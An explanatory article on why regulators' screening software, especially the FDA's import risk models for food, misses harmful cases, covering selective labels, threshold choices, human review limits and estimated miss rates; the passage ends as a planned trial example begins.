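# When a regulator's own AI screening tool misses harms it was meant to catch

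## What do regulators' screening tools do, and what counts as a miss?

Food agencies, medicines regulators, financial supervisors and advertising watchdogs have far more cases than their staff can examine. Many of them therefore use screening tools, software that scores or sorts cases so that officials examine only some of them. The OECD's 2025 overview, *AI in regulatory design and delivery*, lists inspections, market monitoring and complaint handling among the uses, though it puts economic regulators, such as those for energy and telecommunications, at an early stage. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which enforces Britain's advertising code, processed more than 60 million ads in 2025 with its *Active Ad Monitoring system*.

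A flag marks a case for someone to examine. A miss, or false negative, is a harmful case that the tool did not flag, such as contaminated food that goes straight from the port to the shops, or a dangerous side effect that goes unnoticed among thousands of drug reports.

### One shipment, from filing to result

An importer bringing frozen shrimp into the United States files first with US Customs and Border Protection, which sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the data on any product the FDA regulates. The data then enter PREDICT, the FDA's import screening software. The FDA's *Predictive Risk-based Evaluation for Dynamic Import Compliance Tracking* (2026), a privacy assessment of the system, lists the software's inputs: the product and its ingredients, the country of origin, the firms in the transaction and their compliance histories, recalls, laboratory results and past violations.

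*Final Admissibility*, a poster by Parcover, Konduri and colleagues, who are FDA staff and contractors, describes the scoring using data from 2021. Staff write the rules by hand, and one product can trigger several, which together produce a raw risk score. The software converts that score into a percentile and flags the product if it is above a threshold, which varies by product type. If the shrimp score below the threshold, the software releases them without an FDA reviewer looking at them. If they score above it, a reviewer takes over and can ask for more information, a physical examination or a sample, according to the FDA's *Entry Screening Systems and Tools*.

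The examination's findings go into the record and can change the score of the firm's next shipment. If the system learns from examples, the findings also serve as training data. Parcover and colleagues tested such models as a replacement for the hand-written rules, training them on 36 months of past imports with officers' final decisions as the right answers. Models trained this way learn to predict officers' decisions, which are a good stand-in for harm only where the officers were usually right. *Responsible AI in Action* (2026), from New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, warns regulators that such systems tend to repeat and amplify inconsistencies in past decisions. The evidence also includes no findings for shipments that nobody examined, a problem statisticians call selective labels.

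The scoring step comes in several forms:

- Rules are conditions that staff write by hand, as in the FDA's import software.
- Statistical tests look for unusual patterns, such as a side effect that turns up more often with one drug than reports on other drugs would lead one to expect.
- Trained classifiers learn from past outcomes, as did the model in the Food Standards Agency's *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme* record, which predicted hygiene ratings for British food businesses awaiting a first inspection. (It remained a proof of concept, according to the Food Standards Agency's *Developing an AI-based Proof of Concept that prioritises businesses*.)
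- Language models read a case against written instructions. In the trial behind the ASA's *Pulse Report* (2025), staff gave a model the alcohol advertising rules and examples of past rulings, and it flagged ads that seemed to break them.

People disagree about which of these tools count as AI. FDA staff answered "no" to a question on the privacy form about whether PREDICT uses AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Pharmacovigilance* (2025), a report on monitoring the safety of medicines, a working group of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) counts the rule-based triage of the late 1990s as a simple form of AI. The label matters little for misses, since hand-written rules and trained models both leave many items that nobody examines.

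### Four ways a harm gets through

A screening tool cannot flag a harm that never enters its data. Until July 2025, US customs could release certain low-value goods without notifying the FDA, so the FDA's software never received those shipments to score. The FDA then told importers that the exemption had ended and that even entries worth $800 or less must undergo its review. Drug safety data have a similar gap because some bad reactions go unreported. European Pharmaceutical Review noted that the FDA attaches a disclaimer to its public database of reports, saying that because of possible under-reporting, the reports alone cannot establish how often a reaction occurs.

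Other harmful cases reach the tool and score below the threshold. According to the FDA's *Entry Review*, complete, accurate and valid data from importers may lead to a lower risk score for a product and its release without further review. This is probably sensible on average, but a contaminated lot from a careful importer with a clean history looks much like a safe one in the data. Of the four failures, only a low score for a harmful case is a model error in the narrow sense. Even then, whoever set the threshold may bear some of the responsibility, since a lower threshold could have caught the same case with the same score.

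A flag can also have no effect because a person dismisses it. There is little public evidence on this, and the nearest example concerns import alerts, which let officials detain a firm's goods without physically examining them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 274 decisions between October 2011 and July 2018 to take seafood firms and products off such alerts. Its report, *Imported Seafood Safety*, found that the FDA had supported only a small percentage of those decisions with sampling and inspections. Officials therefore lifted a standing warning without fresh physical evidence most of the time, though this does not show that harmful seafood got through. A report on AI in enforcement for ACUS (2024), the US body that advises federal agencies on procedure, concluded more generally that human review of automated decisions "is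 not always meaningful".

Finally, the harm may be one the tool's builders didn't anticipate. *The Average Patient Fallacy* (2025) opens with a hospital example of this, although no regulator was involved. A healthy 23-year-old's lungs failed after a short course of the antibiotic Bactrim for acne, and the hospital's AI early-warning system never issued an alert. The system had been trained mostly on lung failure from sepsis, pneumonia and trauma, so it relied on signs such as rising inflammatory markers and positive cultures. This patient's blood cultures were sterile. Regulators' tools have similar limits. The FDA's import rules encode the agency's current compliance priorities, so a hazard outside those priorities has little to raise its score. The ASA's trial tested ads against only the alcohol section of the code, so it did not test whether they broke other sections.

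A blind spot can be hard to tell apart from an ordinary low score. One rough test is whether a better fit to the same training data would have helped, and for the Bactrim patient it probably would not have.

An investigator has to find out which of these happened, because the remedies differ. Retraining a model may correct a low score, but it does nothing about a shipment that customs never reported or a flagged one that an officer let through. Someone who falls ill from the shrimp has no reason to care about the difference, and the public will tend to see a failure of oversight in every case.

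### Measuring a tool on 10,000 cases

Suppose a tool scores 10,000 shipments, of which 200 are harmful. It flags 1,000, and 120 of those prove harmful.

The base rate, the share of cases that are harmful, is 2%. Sensitivity, which many technical papers call recall, is the share of harmful cases that the tool flags. Here it is 120 out of 200, or 60%. The other 80 harmful shipments pass, so the miss rate is 40%. The hit rate, also called precision or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that prove harmful. Here it is 120 out of 1,000, or 12%.

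A hit rate of 12% is six times the base rate. Officers who opened 1,000 shipments at random would expect to find 20 harmful ones, compared with 120 if they opened 1,000 that the tool had flagged. But most flagged shipments are still harmless, which helps to explain why people dismiss flags. An officer who dismissed every flag without looking would be right 88% of the time, but would let through every harmful shipment the tool had caught.

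Accuracy, the share of all cases that the tool sorts correctly, is the most misleading of the common measures. The tool's accuracy is 90.4%, because it sorted 120 harmful and 8,920 harmless shipments correctly. Software that flagged nothing would score 98%, because 9,800 of the shipments are harmless.

In slides for a symposium on digital transformation, the FDA reported that one of its import models had an accuracy of 72.4%, a sensitivity of 74.3% and a hit rate of 22.4%. Those figures imply that about 10% of the test cases were violations, so a tool that flagged nothing would have been about 90% accurate. The FDA's model is plainly more useful than such a tool, but it still missed about a quarter of the violations in its test data, and the test could cover only cases whose outcome the agency knew.

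The slides also give a historical violation rate of 5.5%, well below the share in the test. The gap matters because the hit rate depends on the base rate as well as on the tool. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) sets out the standard relation, in which *p* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the share of harmless cases that the tool flags by mistake:

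hit rate = (*p* × *s*) / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

If the base rate were 5.5% and the model's other properties stayed the same, the FDA's hit rate would fall from 22.4% to about 13%. The CIOMS working group warns about this effect in drug safety, where developers often add positive cases to a test set because a random sample would contain too few. This makes the measured hit rate too high, and may do the same to sensitivity if developers add cases that are easy to find.

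### Moving the threshold

The regulator can lower the threshold to reduce misses without improving the tool, but this creates more work. The middle row of the table below is the example above, and the other rows use invented but plausible numbers for the same 10,000 shipments.

| Threshold | Flagged | Harmful and flagged | Misses | Sensitivity | Hit rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
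| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0% | none | 98% |
| High | 300 | 60 | 140 | 30% | 20% | 96.2% |
| Middle | 1,000 | 120 | 80 | 60% | 12% | 90.4% |
| Low | 3,000 | 170 | 30 | 85% | 5.7% | 71.4% |
| Flag everything | 10,000 | 200 | 0 | 100% | 2% | 2% |

Accuracy falls with each row of the table as misses decrease, so a regulator that tuned its tool for accuracy would flag nothing. Each additional harmful shipment also takes more examinations to find. At the middle threshold, officers examine about eight shipments for every harmful one they find. Lowering the threshold from middle to low adds 2,000 examinations and catches 50 more harmful shipments, or 40 examinations for each.

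Whether 40 examinations are worthwhile depends on the harm. They may be justified to prevent an outbreak of food poisoning but excessive for a misprinted label. The CIOMS working group advises setting the balance by how serious the consequences of each kind of error are. The rarer the harm, the more false alarms a tool tends to raise for each real case it catches. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) reports on a contest to detect early cancerous changes in the gullet from medical images. When the organisers required the software to catch nearly all of them, fewer than 4% of each team's alarms were correct, which means at least 24 false alarms for each real case.

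The choice of thresholds is partly administrative. Parcover and colleagues wrote that, at the time of their poster, FDA staff reassessed the import thresholds by hand once a year, and changes waited on the directors of the agency's product centres. They also wrote that there was no auditing protocol to ensure that the rules were performing as intended.

The paper judged its models by the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and hit rate into one number (their harmonic mean) and gives false alarms and misses equal weight. The existing rules typically scored between 0.6 and 0.7. Such a score gives little information about how many violations a tool misses. A tool with 50% sensitivity and a 93% hit rate scores 0.65, and so does a tool with those two figures reversed, but the first misses half of the violations and the second misses 7%.

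Even a correct sensitivity figure measures only the tool's performance, not the regulator's. In the example of the 10,000 shipments, another 50 harmful ones might have come in under an exemption without reaching the software, and officers might have dismissed 20 of the 120 harmful shipments it flagged. The tool's sensitivity would still be 60%, but the regulator would have stopped only 100 of 250 harmful shipments, or 40%. Neither figure would include shrimp shipments carrying a contaminant that no laboratory was testing for, because nobody would have counted them as harmful.

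## Why do the regulator's own records hide the misses?

In the example of the 10,000 shipments, we could calculate the tool's sensitivity of 60% only because the example stated how many shipments were harmful. A real regulator would know that its officers had opened 1,000 flagged shipments and found 120 harmful ones. Nobody would have opened the other 9,000, so the 80 harmful shipments among them would be recorded as ordinary releases. From those records, the regulator would count 120 harmful shipments, all flagged, and conclude that the tool's sensitivity was 100%.

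The records would show no misses for any tool, even one that picked its 1,000 shipments at random. With random picks, officers would have found about 20 harmful shipments, and about 180 would have gone through.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this problem in the machine learning literature in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their example was bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases them. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields where researchers have met the problem, including child welfare, policing, financial auditing and social media moderation.

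Medical statisticians described this problem much earlier and call it verification bias. Doctors usually recommend a prostate biopsy only to men whose blood test is above some threshold, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer. Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983, but many researchers have overlooked the bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980, and 26% of them had verification bias that the researchers had not recognised. Another review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

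The hit rate, by contrast, stays unbiased as long as only the test result determines who gets checked, according to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*. A regulator could therefore publish an accurate hit rate of 12% next to a meaningless sensitivity of 100%. If officers also pick cases on other grounds, such as a tip-off, the hit rate becomes unreliable too.

### One harmful shipment among 90

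Suppose the regulator also picks 90 of the 9,000 unflagged shipments at random, opens them and finds one that is harmful. It now knows of 121 harmful shipments, of which the tool flagged 120, so the naive sensitivity is 99%.

That figure is wrong because officers opened every flagged shipment but only one in 100 of the others. Each shipment in the random check stands for 100, so the single find stands for about 100 misses. If *F* is the number of harmful shipments among those flagged, *N* the number unflagged, *n* the number of those that officers check and *m* the number of harmful ones they find, then

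estimated sensitivity = *F* / (*F* + *m* × *N* / *n*)

which here is 120 / (120 + 1 × 9,000 / 90), or 120/220. The estimate falls from 99% to 55%.

The true figure in the example is 60%, so the correction worked well, though partly by luck. The next table shows the results that a random check of 90 could produce when the tool has missed 80 shipments.

| Harmful shipments found in the check | Chance of this result | Estimated sensitivity |
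|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 100% |
| 1 | 36% | 55% |
| 2 | 14% | 38% |
| 3 or more | 5% | 29% or less |

The check will most likely find no misses, and a regulator that took this at face value would again conclude that the tool's sensitivity is 100%. Finding one miss would show little more than that the tool isn't perfect. A standard 95% confidence interval would then run from about 3 misses in total to about 540, which puts the tool's sensitivity between 18% and 98%. A larger check would narrow the range, but how large it must be depends on how rare the misses are.

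Cronin and Vickers (2008) showed how fragile such corrections are in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. In their invented cancer screening programme, 100 of 500 patients have abnormal scans. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Another 40 patients have a biopsy despite a normal scan, and 5 of them have cancer. Counting only the patients who had a biopsy gives a sensitivity of 91%, and correcting for those who didn't gives 57%. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected figure would have been 77%, and one fewer would have raised it another ten points, to 87%.

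They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which only 10% had the definitive test, mostly people with high scores. The corrected results were close to the truth on average but varied so widely that the study was about as precise as one in which 100 people all had the test. The word "inadequate" in the title is fair for a single study with few known misses, but less fair to the correction itself, because the problem is a shortage of checks on people who tested negative. Regulators are likely to have the same shortage, because a decent tool passes few harmful cases.

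The weighting also works only if the check is random. If officers had opened those 90 shipments because they looked odd, the one harmful shipment would represent far fewer than 100 others, and multiplying by 100 would overstate the number of misses. Most agencies probably have some finds like this on file, from tip-offs or an officer's hunch. These prove that the tool misses things, but nobody can calculate a miss rate from them without knowing how likely officers were to open each shipment.

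The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) explains this problem to the companies the agency regulates. It recommends that test makers who cannot run the definitive test on everyone run it on a suitable subset, such as a random one, and adjust the results. It warns that the simple formulas would give biased estimates of sensitivity, and that adding more subjects does not reduce bias. The guidance isn't binding and doesn't cover the agency's own import software, but the same reasoning applies, since the FDA would learn nothing about unflagged shipments by opening another 10,000 flagged ones.

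Selective labels also make it harder for a regulator to replace its tool. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that made small loans and wanted to know whether software could do better than its loan officers. Repayment records showed who was right when an officer had approved a loan that the software would have refused. But when the officer had refused a loan that the software would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. The most anyone could do was calculate the result twice, assuming first that all of those applicants would have repaid and then that none would.

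When a food regulator tests a new screening tool on past records, it has no right answer for shipments that the tool would flag but nobody opened at the time. These include every shipment that the old tool missed and the new one would have caught. The test has to leave them out or guess whether they were harmful. Parcover and colleagues treated officers' past decisions in the FDA's import data as the right answers. Under this method, a released shipment counts as harmless, so flagging it counts as a false alarm even if it was harmful. This favours tools that resemble the old one.

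### Retraining on the tool's own inspections

A model trained on past inspections inherits the same gap, which *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes using probabilities. The regulator wants P(*Y* | *X*), the chance that a shipment is harmful (*Y*) given its data (*X*). The model instead estimates P(*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1), the same chance but only among shipments that someone decided to examine (*D* = 1).

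Contamination rates can differ a great deal between examined and unexamined shipments, because officers act on information that isn't in the model's data. Suppose that 2% of shipments from firms with clean records carry a contaminant that leaves no trace in the paperwork. Officers examine half of these because of tip-offs or a strange smell, but only 5% of the clean firms' other shipments. The odds of contamination are then ten times as high among examined shipments as among all shipments from clean firms (50% divided by 5%), so about 17% of the examined shipments are contaminated, against about 1% of the unexamined ones.

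Now suppose that officers examine every shipment from firms with bad records, and that 2% of those shipments carry the same hidden contaminant and another 10% have faults that the paperwork does predict, so 12% are harmful. A model trained only on examined shipments would rank clean firms as riskier than bad ones, at 17% against 12%. This ranking is backwards, because only 2% of all shipments from clean firms are contaminated. Officers who followed it would open more of the clean firms' unexamined shipments, only about 1% of which are contaminated.

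Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) worked out this mechanism in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* and then looked for it in hospital data. They trained three models to predict from electrocardiograms (ECGs) who would go on to need a stent or bypass, using patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. Each model's score was how often it ranked a patient with the bad outcome above a patient without it, so 0.5 is chance. The models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 among the examined patients, but between 0.381 and 0.478, which is worse than chance, among patients whom doctors had not sent for testing.

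Nobody knew which of the untested patients had blocked arteries, so for the second set of scores Schubert and colleagues used deaths and other serious heart events within 30 days as a stand-in. This measure is imperfect because some missed cases never lead to such an event and some events have other causes. A further experiment supports the explanation, though. Models trained on kinds of heart attack that show up clearly on an ECG still scored 0.680 to 0.709 among the untested, while a model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.310. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on a regulator's inspection data, but the same failure could occur at any agency whose officers act on information the model doesn't have.

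Retraining can widen the gap. In *Beyond Ads*, Henderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) warn that an algorithm that picks its own training data can reinforce its own assumptions. They say this could happen at the US Environmental Protection Agency. If inspectors keep returning to one plant while another pollutes more often, they never collect the findings that would correct the model. They also cite Ensign and colleagues, who showed that predictive policing software could keep sending officers to the same neighbourhoods even when crime rates were random.

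The regulator's usual statistics can improve while this is going on. Suppose the 10,000 shipments come from two groups of firms, familiar ones and newcomers. In the first year the tool flags 800 shipments from familiar firms, of which 110 are harmful, and 200 from newcomers, of which 10 are harmful. It misses 40 harmful shipments in each group. After retraining, the tool concentrates on the group with the higher hit rate, so in the second year it flags 1,000 shipments from familiar firms and none from newcomers. That same year, a contaminated ingredient doubles the number of harmful shipments from newcomers, from 50 to 100.

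| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful and flagged | 120 | 130 |
| Hit rate | 12% | 13% |
| Misses | 80 | 120 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 52% |

The regulator can see only the top three rows, which all look fine. Officers found more harmful shipments with the same number of examinations. But misses rose by half, and the next round of training data will contain no recent shipments from newcomers.

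The first retraining was a reasonable decision. If the newcomers had stayed as they were, misses would have fallen from 80 to 70. The damage came from sending nobody to check whether they had changed. Computer scientists call this the trade-off between exploiting existing knowledge and exploring to gain more. An agency that keeps some random inspections catches less this year so that it can learn where to look next year. For example, Brazil's federal audit agency used to choose local governments for corruption audits at random. According to Henderson and colleagues, a later analysis found that a trained classifier would have caught nearly twice as much corruption.

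Some agencies have to accept that tradeoff anyway. The US Internal Revenue Service audits at most about 1% of individual tax returns, and it needs those audits both to recover money and to reliably estimate how much tax goes unpaid overall. Auditing the riskiest returns is a good way to recover money but a poor way to estimate the total.

Firms can also reinforce this feedback loop. Henderson and colleagues describe how a group of similar companies might pool their money and fight every audit. After enough failed cases, the algorithm could rank the group as a poor use of auditors' time and stop selecting it. Even without such tactics, the labels contain errors, since two inspectors may record the same premises differently.

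### Does human review help?

Human review, which agencies often cite in response to worries about AI, can correct false alarms but not misses if the reviewer sees only flagged cases. In the original example, a perfect reviewer would dismiss all 880 harmless shipments among the 1,000 flagged and keep the 120 harmful ones. That would raise the hit rate from 12% to 100% but leave sensitivity at 60%, or lower if the reviewer mistakenly dismissed any harmful shipments.

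The regulator could instead have people check what the tool passed. But people are bad at finding rare things, and harm is even rarer there than in the full stream because the tool has already removed the easier cases. In the example, 80 of the 9,000 unflagged shipments are harmful, or 0.9%, compared with 2% overall. A better tool would lower that share further.

Wolfe and colleagues (2005) showed this in the laboratory. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The effect may be stronger when targets are even rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players looking for 78 kinds of illegal item spotted 92% of the items that turned up more than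 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time.

The finding has held up well. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could still tell them from other items about as well, but they were much more inclined to say that no target was there. The average shift was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations. This is probably somewhat of an overestimate, because the smaller studies reported the biggest effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners.

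Radiologists also miss many cancers in ordinary work. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports an experiment in which researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into an urban hospital's normal workload over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers.

If an officer reviewing the 9,000 unflagged shipments also missed 30%, the review would catch 56 of the 80 harmful ones and raise overall sensitivity from 60% to 88%. That would take about 160 reviews for each harmful shipment found, and the regulator bought the tool to avoid that kind of workload. The 30% is a guess here, because reading an import entry is a different task from searching a picture, and a contaminated lot's entry may contain no sign of the problem.

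When targets are rare, people shift towards answering "nothing there", and this shift was larger in experiments that told them after each trial whether they had been right. Almost all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people come to expect nothing. In some realistic tasks without feedback, such as spotting road hazards, rarity did not produce the usual bias. Officers who review unflagged cases may therefore be less prone to it, since they seldom hear how those cases turned out, but they also have no way of learning what they missed.

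Attempts to make people search more carefully have had disappointing results. In *No stone unturned*, participants had to turn virtual cubes around to find a letter on their sides. They missed letters more often when letters were rare, though they didn't give up any sooner. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of trials and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list remedies that failed in earlier work, including showing people which parts of an image they had not looked at, filming them, and making them wait before answering. Having two people search gave mixed results.

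One remedy that worked in Becker and colleagues' experiments was to add extra searches with feedback. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. The students got better at finding those Ts, with no significant rise in false alarms, when 50 displays with feedback were added. This worked whether the added displays all had a T and were scattered through the session, or half had a T and came in one batch. Airports do something similar when they project fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage. But when students had to look for two different letters, they improved mainly at finding the one that appeared more often in the extra displays. A regulator that planted known cases of salmonella in its officers' workload would probably get better at finding salmonella, but might get no better at finding a contaminant it had not thought of.

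A reviewer who knows what the tool decided is also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and stop looking. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Food Safety and Authenticity*, by the Science Council that advises Britain's Food Standards Agency, describes a workshop where one participant warned that AI gives an answer and "lulls into false sense of security". Others feared "automation creep", in which a system gradually takes over decisions that nobody formally gave it. These participants know the industry, but their opinions don't show how often reviewers defer to a tool that is wrong.

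A regulator could test how its tool affects officers' accuracy by showing the tool's verdict to a randomly chosen group of officers and hiding it from the rest. Ben-Michael and colleagues proved, as D'Amour explains, that such a trial can measure the difference in accuracy between people with and without AI help, even though outcomes are missing for cases nobody pursued. The comparison works because both groups of officers draw on the same mix of cases.

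Human review has the best chance of catching a tool's errors when the reviewer has information that the tool lacks. Doctors can diagnose unstable angina in patients with normal ECGs because they also ask about symptoms and order other tests. At the Food Standards Agency workshop, someone pointed out that AI may accept falsified records as genuine, whereas an auditor might notice that workers on different shifts had filled in the log with the same pen. An officer who only rereads the data behind a low score has no extra information, and may well make the same mistake as the tool for the same reasons.

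## How much unsafe food do import screening models miss?

Nobody knows how much unsafe food gets past US import screening, because the FDA tests only a tiny share of what arrives. But the agency has published enough about four of its newer models to estimate what share of violations they miss among the products it does test. The estimates range from about 29% for spoiled seafood to about 85% for seafood with illegal antibiotic residues.

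In fiscal 2025, the FDA (2026) reviewed nearly 75 million import lines, each of which is one product in a shipment, and collected more than 25,000 samples. Those figures include drugs, medical devices and everything else the agency regulates. Even if every sample had come from an import, the FDA would have sampled only about one line in 3,000.

The FDA physically inspects less than 1% of the about 15 million food shipments imported each year, according to *Data & AI in Food Safety Workshop* (2026), a presentation to the Association of Food and Drug Officials. Some of those inspections involve no laboratory test, since an officer may only look at the goods or read the label. The FDA made decisions on 58 million import lines for all products, not just food, in 2024 and 75 million in 2025. The end of the customs exemption for low-value goods may explain part of the increase.

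### PREDICT's record

PREDICT's hand-written rules mostly react to a firm's history and to anything unusual for that firm. *A Summary of the United States Food and Drug Administrations’ Food Safety Program for Imported Seafood* gives the example of a firm that has always imported fresh seafood and suddenly imports canned seafood. The software detects the change, and the FDA may decide to examine the new product.

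The best outside evidence on the rules is GAO's *Imported Food Safety* (2016). Using data from fiscal 2012 to 2014, the auditors found that food with higher scores was more likely to break safety or labelling rules, and concluded that PREDICT was generally working as intended. This is good evidence that the scores rank shipments sensibly, but it doesn't show how many violations received low scores. A tool can rank shipments well and still miss many violations, as the invented tool in the earlier example does.

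The FDA did its own evaluation of PREDICT in 2013 and made 24 recommendations, including that the agency develop ongoing measures of the software's performance. In August 2017 it told GAO that it had started work on this recommendation. Meanwhile, the software went from clearing 26% of entries without human review in 2014 to clearing 62% of lines in 2016, after customs introduced a new central system. The FDA counted this as progress because reviewers spent less time on low-risk products. It probably was progress if those products were in fact low-risk.

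More recent results also mostly concern speed. ImportShield merged five regional review teams into one in August 2025, and the FDA reported 66% faster processing and 20% fewer staff hours in its first four months. The FDA also said that a pilot for the programme identified 36% more high-risk products for further testing, but it did not say how many turned out to be unsafe.

### Four newer models

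The FDA has also built models that learn from past test results, and it plans to use more AI in import screening, according to the FDA's *Human Foods Program 2026 Priority Deliverables* (2026). The FDA's *Needle in a Haystack*, a set of slides from 2023, describes four import models. All use boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, with each new tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Each model predicts one kind of violation:

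- The pathogen model covers most foods and predicts whether a test would find bacteria such as salmonella, listeria or harmful *E. coli*.
- The toxic elements model also covers most foods and looks for unsafe levels of lead, arsenic, mercury and similar contaminants.
- The decomposition model predicts whether imported seafood would fail a sensory test for spoilage, which can produce toxic compounds such as histamine.
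- The antibiotics model predicts whether imported seafood contains unapproved antibiotics above a safe threshold.

The models make predictions for a whole supply chain, such as tuna from a particular firm, so they can learn that a firm's tuna is often spoiled, but they presumably can't distinguish a bad lot from the rest of that firm's tuna.

FDA staff test each model in three stages. They first train it on 80% of the historical data and test it on the other 20%. Next, they run it in the background while officers choose samples as usual, and compare its predictions with the laboratory results. Finally, officers use the predictions to help decide which products to sample.

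### What the field results imply

The FDA published figures from the second stage, with data up to October 2023. They include each model's accuracy, hit rate and base rate but not its sensitivity, which can be calculated from the other three.

Let *p* be the base rate, *a* the accuracy, *h* the hit rate and *g* the share of samples that the model flagged. A model makes two kinds of error. False alarms are *g*(1 − *h*) of all samples, and misses are *p* − *gh*. Accuracy is whatever remains after subtracting both from 1, so

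*a* = 1 − *p* − *g*(1 − 2*h*)

which rearranges to

*g* = (1 − *p* − *a*) / (1 − 2*h*) and sensitivity = *gh* / *p*

For the decomposition model, *g* is (1 − 0.046 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.226), or 29%. Its sensitivity is then 0.29 × 0.113 / 0.046, or about 71%. We, not the FDA, calculated the last two columns of the table.

| Hazard | Samples | Accuracy | Hit rate | Base rate | Share flagged | Sensitivity |
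|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | 3,726 | 73% | 5.5% | 3.4% | 27% | 43% |
| Toxic elements | 1,355 | 78% | 18.3% | 11.4% | 17% | 27% |
| Decomposition | 2,133 | 73% | 11.3% | 4.6% | 29% | 71% |
| Antibiotics | 977 | 91% | 11.1% | 4.4% | 6% | 15% |

The antibiotics model has the highest accuracy and the lowest sensitivity of the four because it flagged so few samples. All four models are less accurate than software that flagged nothing, which would have scored 95.6% for antibiotics.

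A fairer comparison is with picking the same number of samples at random. The pathogen model flagged 27% of samples and caught 43% of the violations, while picking 27% of samples at random would have caught 27%. The decomposition model did better, catching 71% of violations compared with 29% for random picks. So the models help, as the FDA concluded from their hit rates, but three of the four missed more than half of the violations.

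The FDA gave accuracy only to the nearest percentage point, so sensitivity could be anywhere from 41% to 45% for pathogens, 25% to 28% for toxic elements, 68% to 74% for decomposition and 13% to 17% for antibiotics. The numbers of violations are also small. For antibiotics, the reported figures fit only if the model caught 6 or 7 of 43 violations. With so few violations, its underlying sensitivity could be anywhere from about 7% to 30%.

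The calculation also assumes that the FDA's "baseline violative rate" covers the same samples as the other columns. The agency might instead have meant the rate among samples the model did not flag. Sensitivity would then be lower for every hazard, at about 36% for pathogens, 22% for toxic elements, 47% for decomposition and 13% for antibiotics.

The decomposition model's results give some reason to prefer the first reading. In the test on old data described earlier, its sensitivity was 74.3% and its hit rate was 22.4%. Its hit rate fell to 11.3% in the field, but violations were also rarer there. If its sensitivity and false alarm rate had stayed the same, the standard formula would give a hit rate of 11.4% at a base rate of 4.6%. The model therefore seems to have worked about as well in the field as in the test, which fits a sensitivity of 71% much better than 47%.

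### Most imports never enter the calculation

All of these figures cover only products that the FDA chose to sample. The models could do better or worse on the rest, a problem that also arose with the heart patients whom doctors never tested. Officers were probably already choosing products that looked risky. In the 2023 field results, the pathogen model alone flagged 27% of the samples, whereas the FDA reported in a later version of *Needle in a Haystack* that its models predicted violations for only about 8% of all import lines. The two figures may come from different versions of the models.

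A bigger problem is that the FDA can't test most of what its models flag. If they flag 8% of 15 million food lines a year, that is 1.2 million lines. The agency's 25,000 or so samples would cover about 2% of those, even if it sampled nothing else. The FDA also reported that 35% of the flagged supply chains had never been sampled. It presented this as a benefit, because the models can direct officers to places they have overlooked. That seems right, but it also means that nobody has checked the models' predictions for those supply chains.

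If 1% of food lines broke safety rules, there would be 150,000 violations a year. If the FDA spent all 25,000 samples on imported food and matched the best hit rate in the table, 18.3%, it would find about 4,600 of them, or 3%. This is a rough calculation because the 1% is invented. Importers also have other reasons to keep their food safe, such as their customers' own tests. Still, doubling the models' sensitivity would help the FDA find few of the other violations unless it could also examine more of the food they flagged.

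The closest published estimate of an overall miss rate at US ports is for plant pests. Liebhold and colleagues estimated that about 72% of infested plant shipments passed through undetected, according to *Pest risk assessment of Spodoptera frugiperda for the European Union*. That figure is for human inspections of live plants, where an inspector at least has a chance of seeing the problem.

### A trial that could have measured the misses

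The FDA designed an experiment that would have largely answered how much unsafe food its screening model misses. The experiment was part of the third phase of a pilot of AI for imported seafood. The agency began that phase in August 2022 and expected to finish it in late fiscal 2023 (FDA, 2022). In the earlier phases, it had tried a model on past data and then at all 328 ports of entry. It called the port trial a success, citing the model's ability to recommend within seconds whether to take a sample.

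In the third phase, the FDA planned to take 2,000 samples, half to test for pathogens and half for decomposition, and to divide each half equally among four groups. Group A would contain products flagged by both PREDICT and the new model, group B those flagged only by the new model, group C those flagged only by PREDICT, and group D those flagged by neither. The officers collecting the samples would not know each product's group, so they could not search harder in the groups they expected to be worse.

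Group D matters most for counting misses, because any violation there got past both systems. The example below uses invented results to show the calculation for one hazard.

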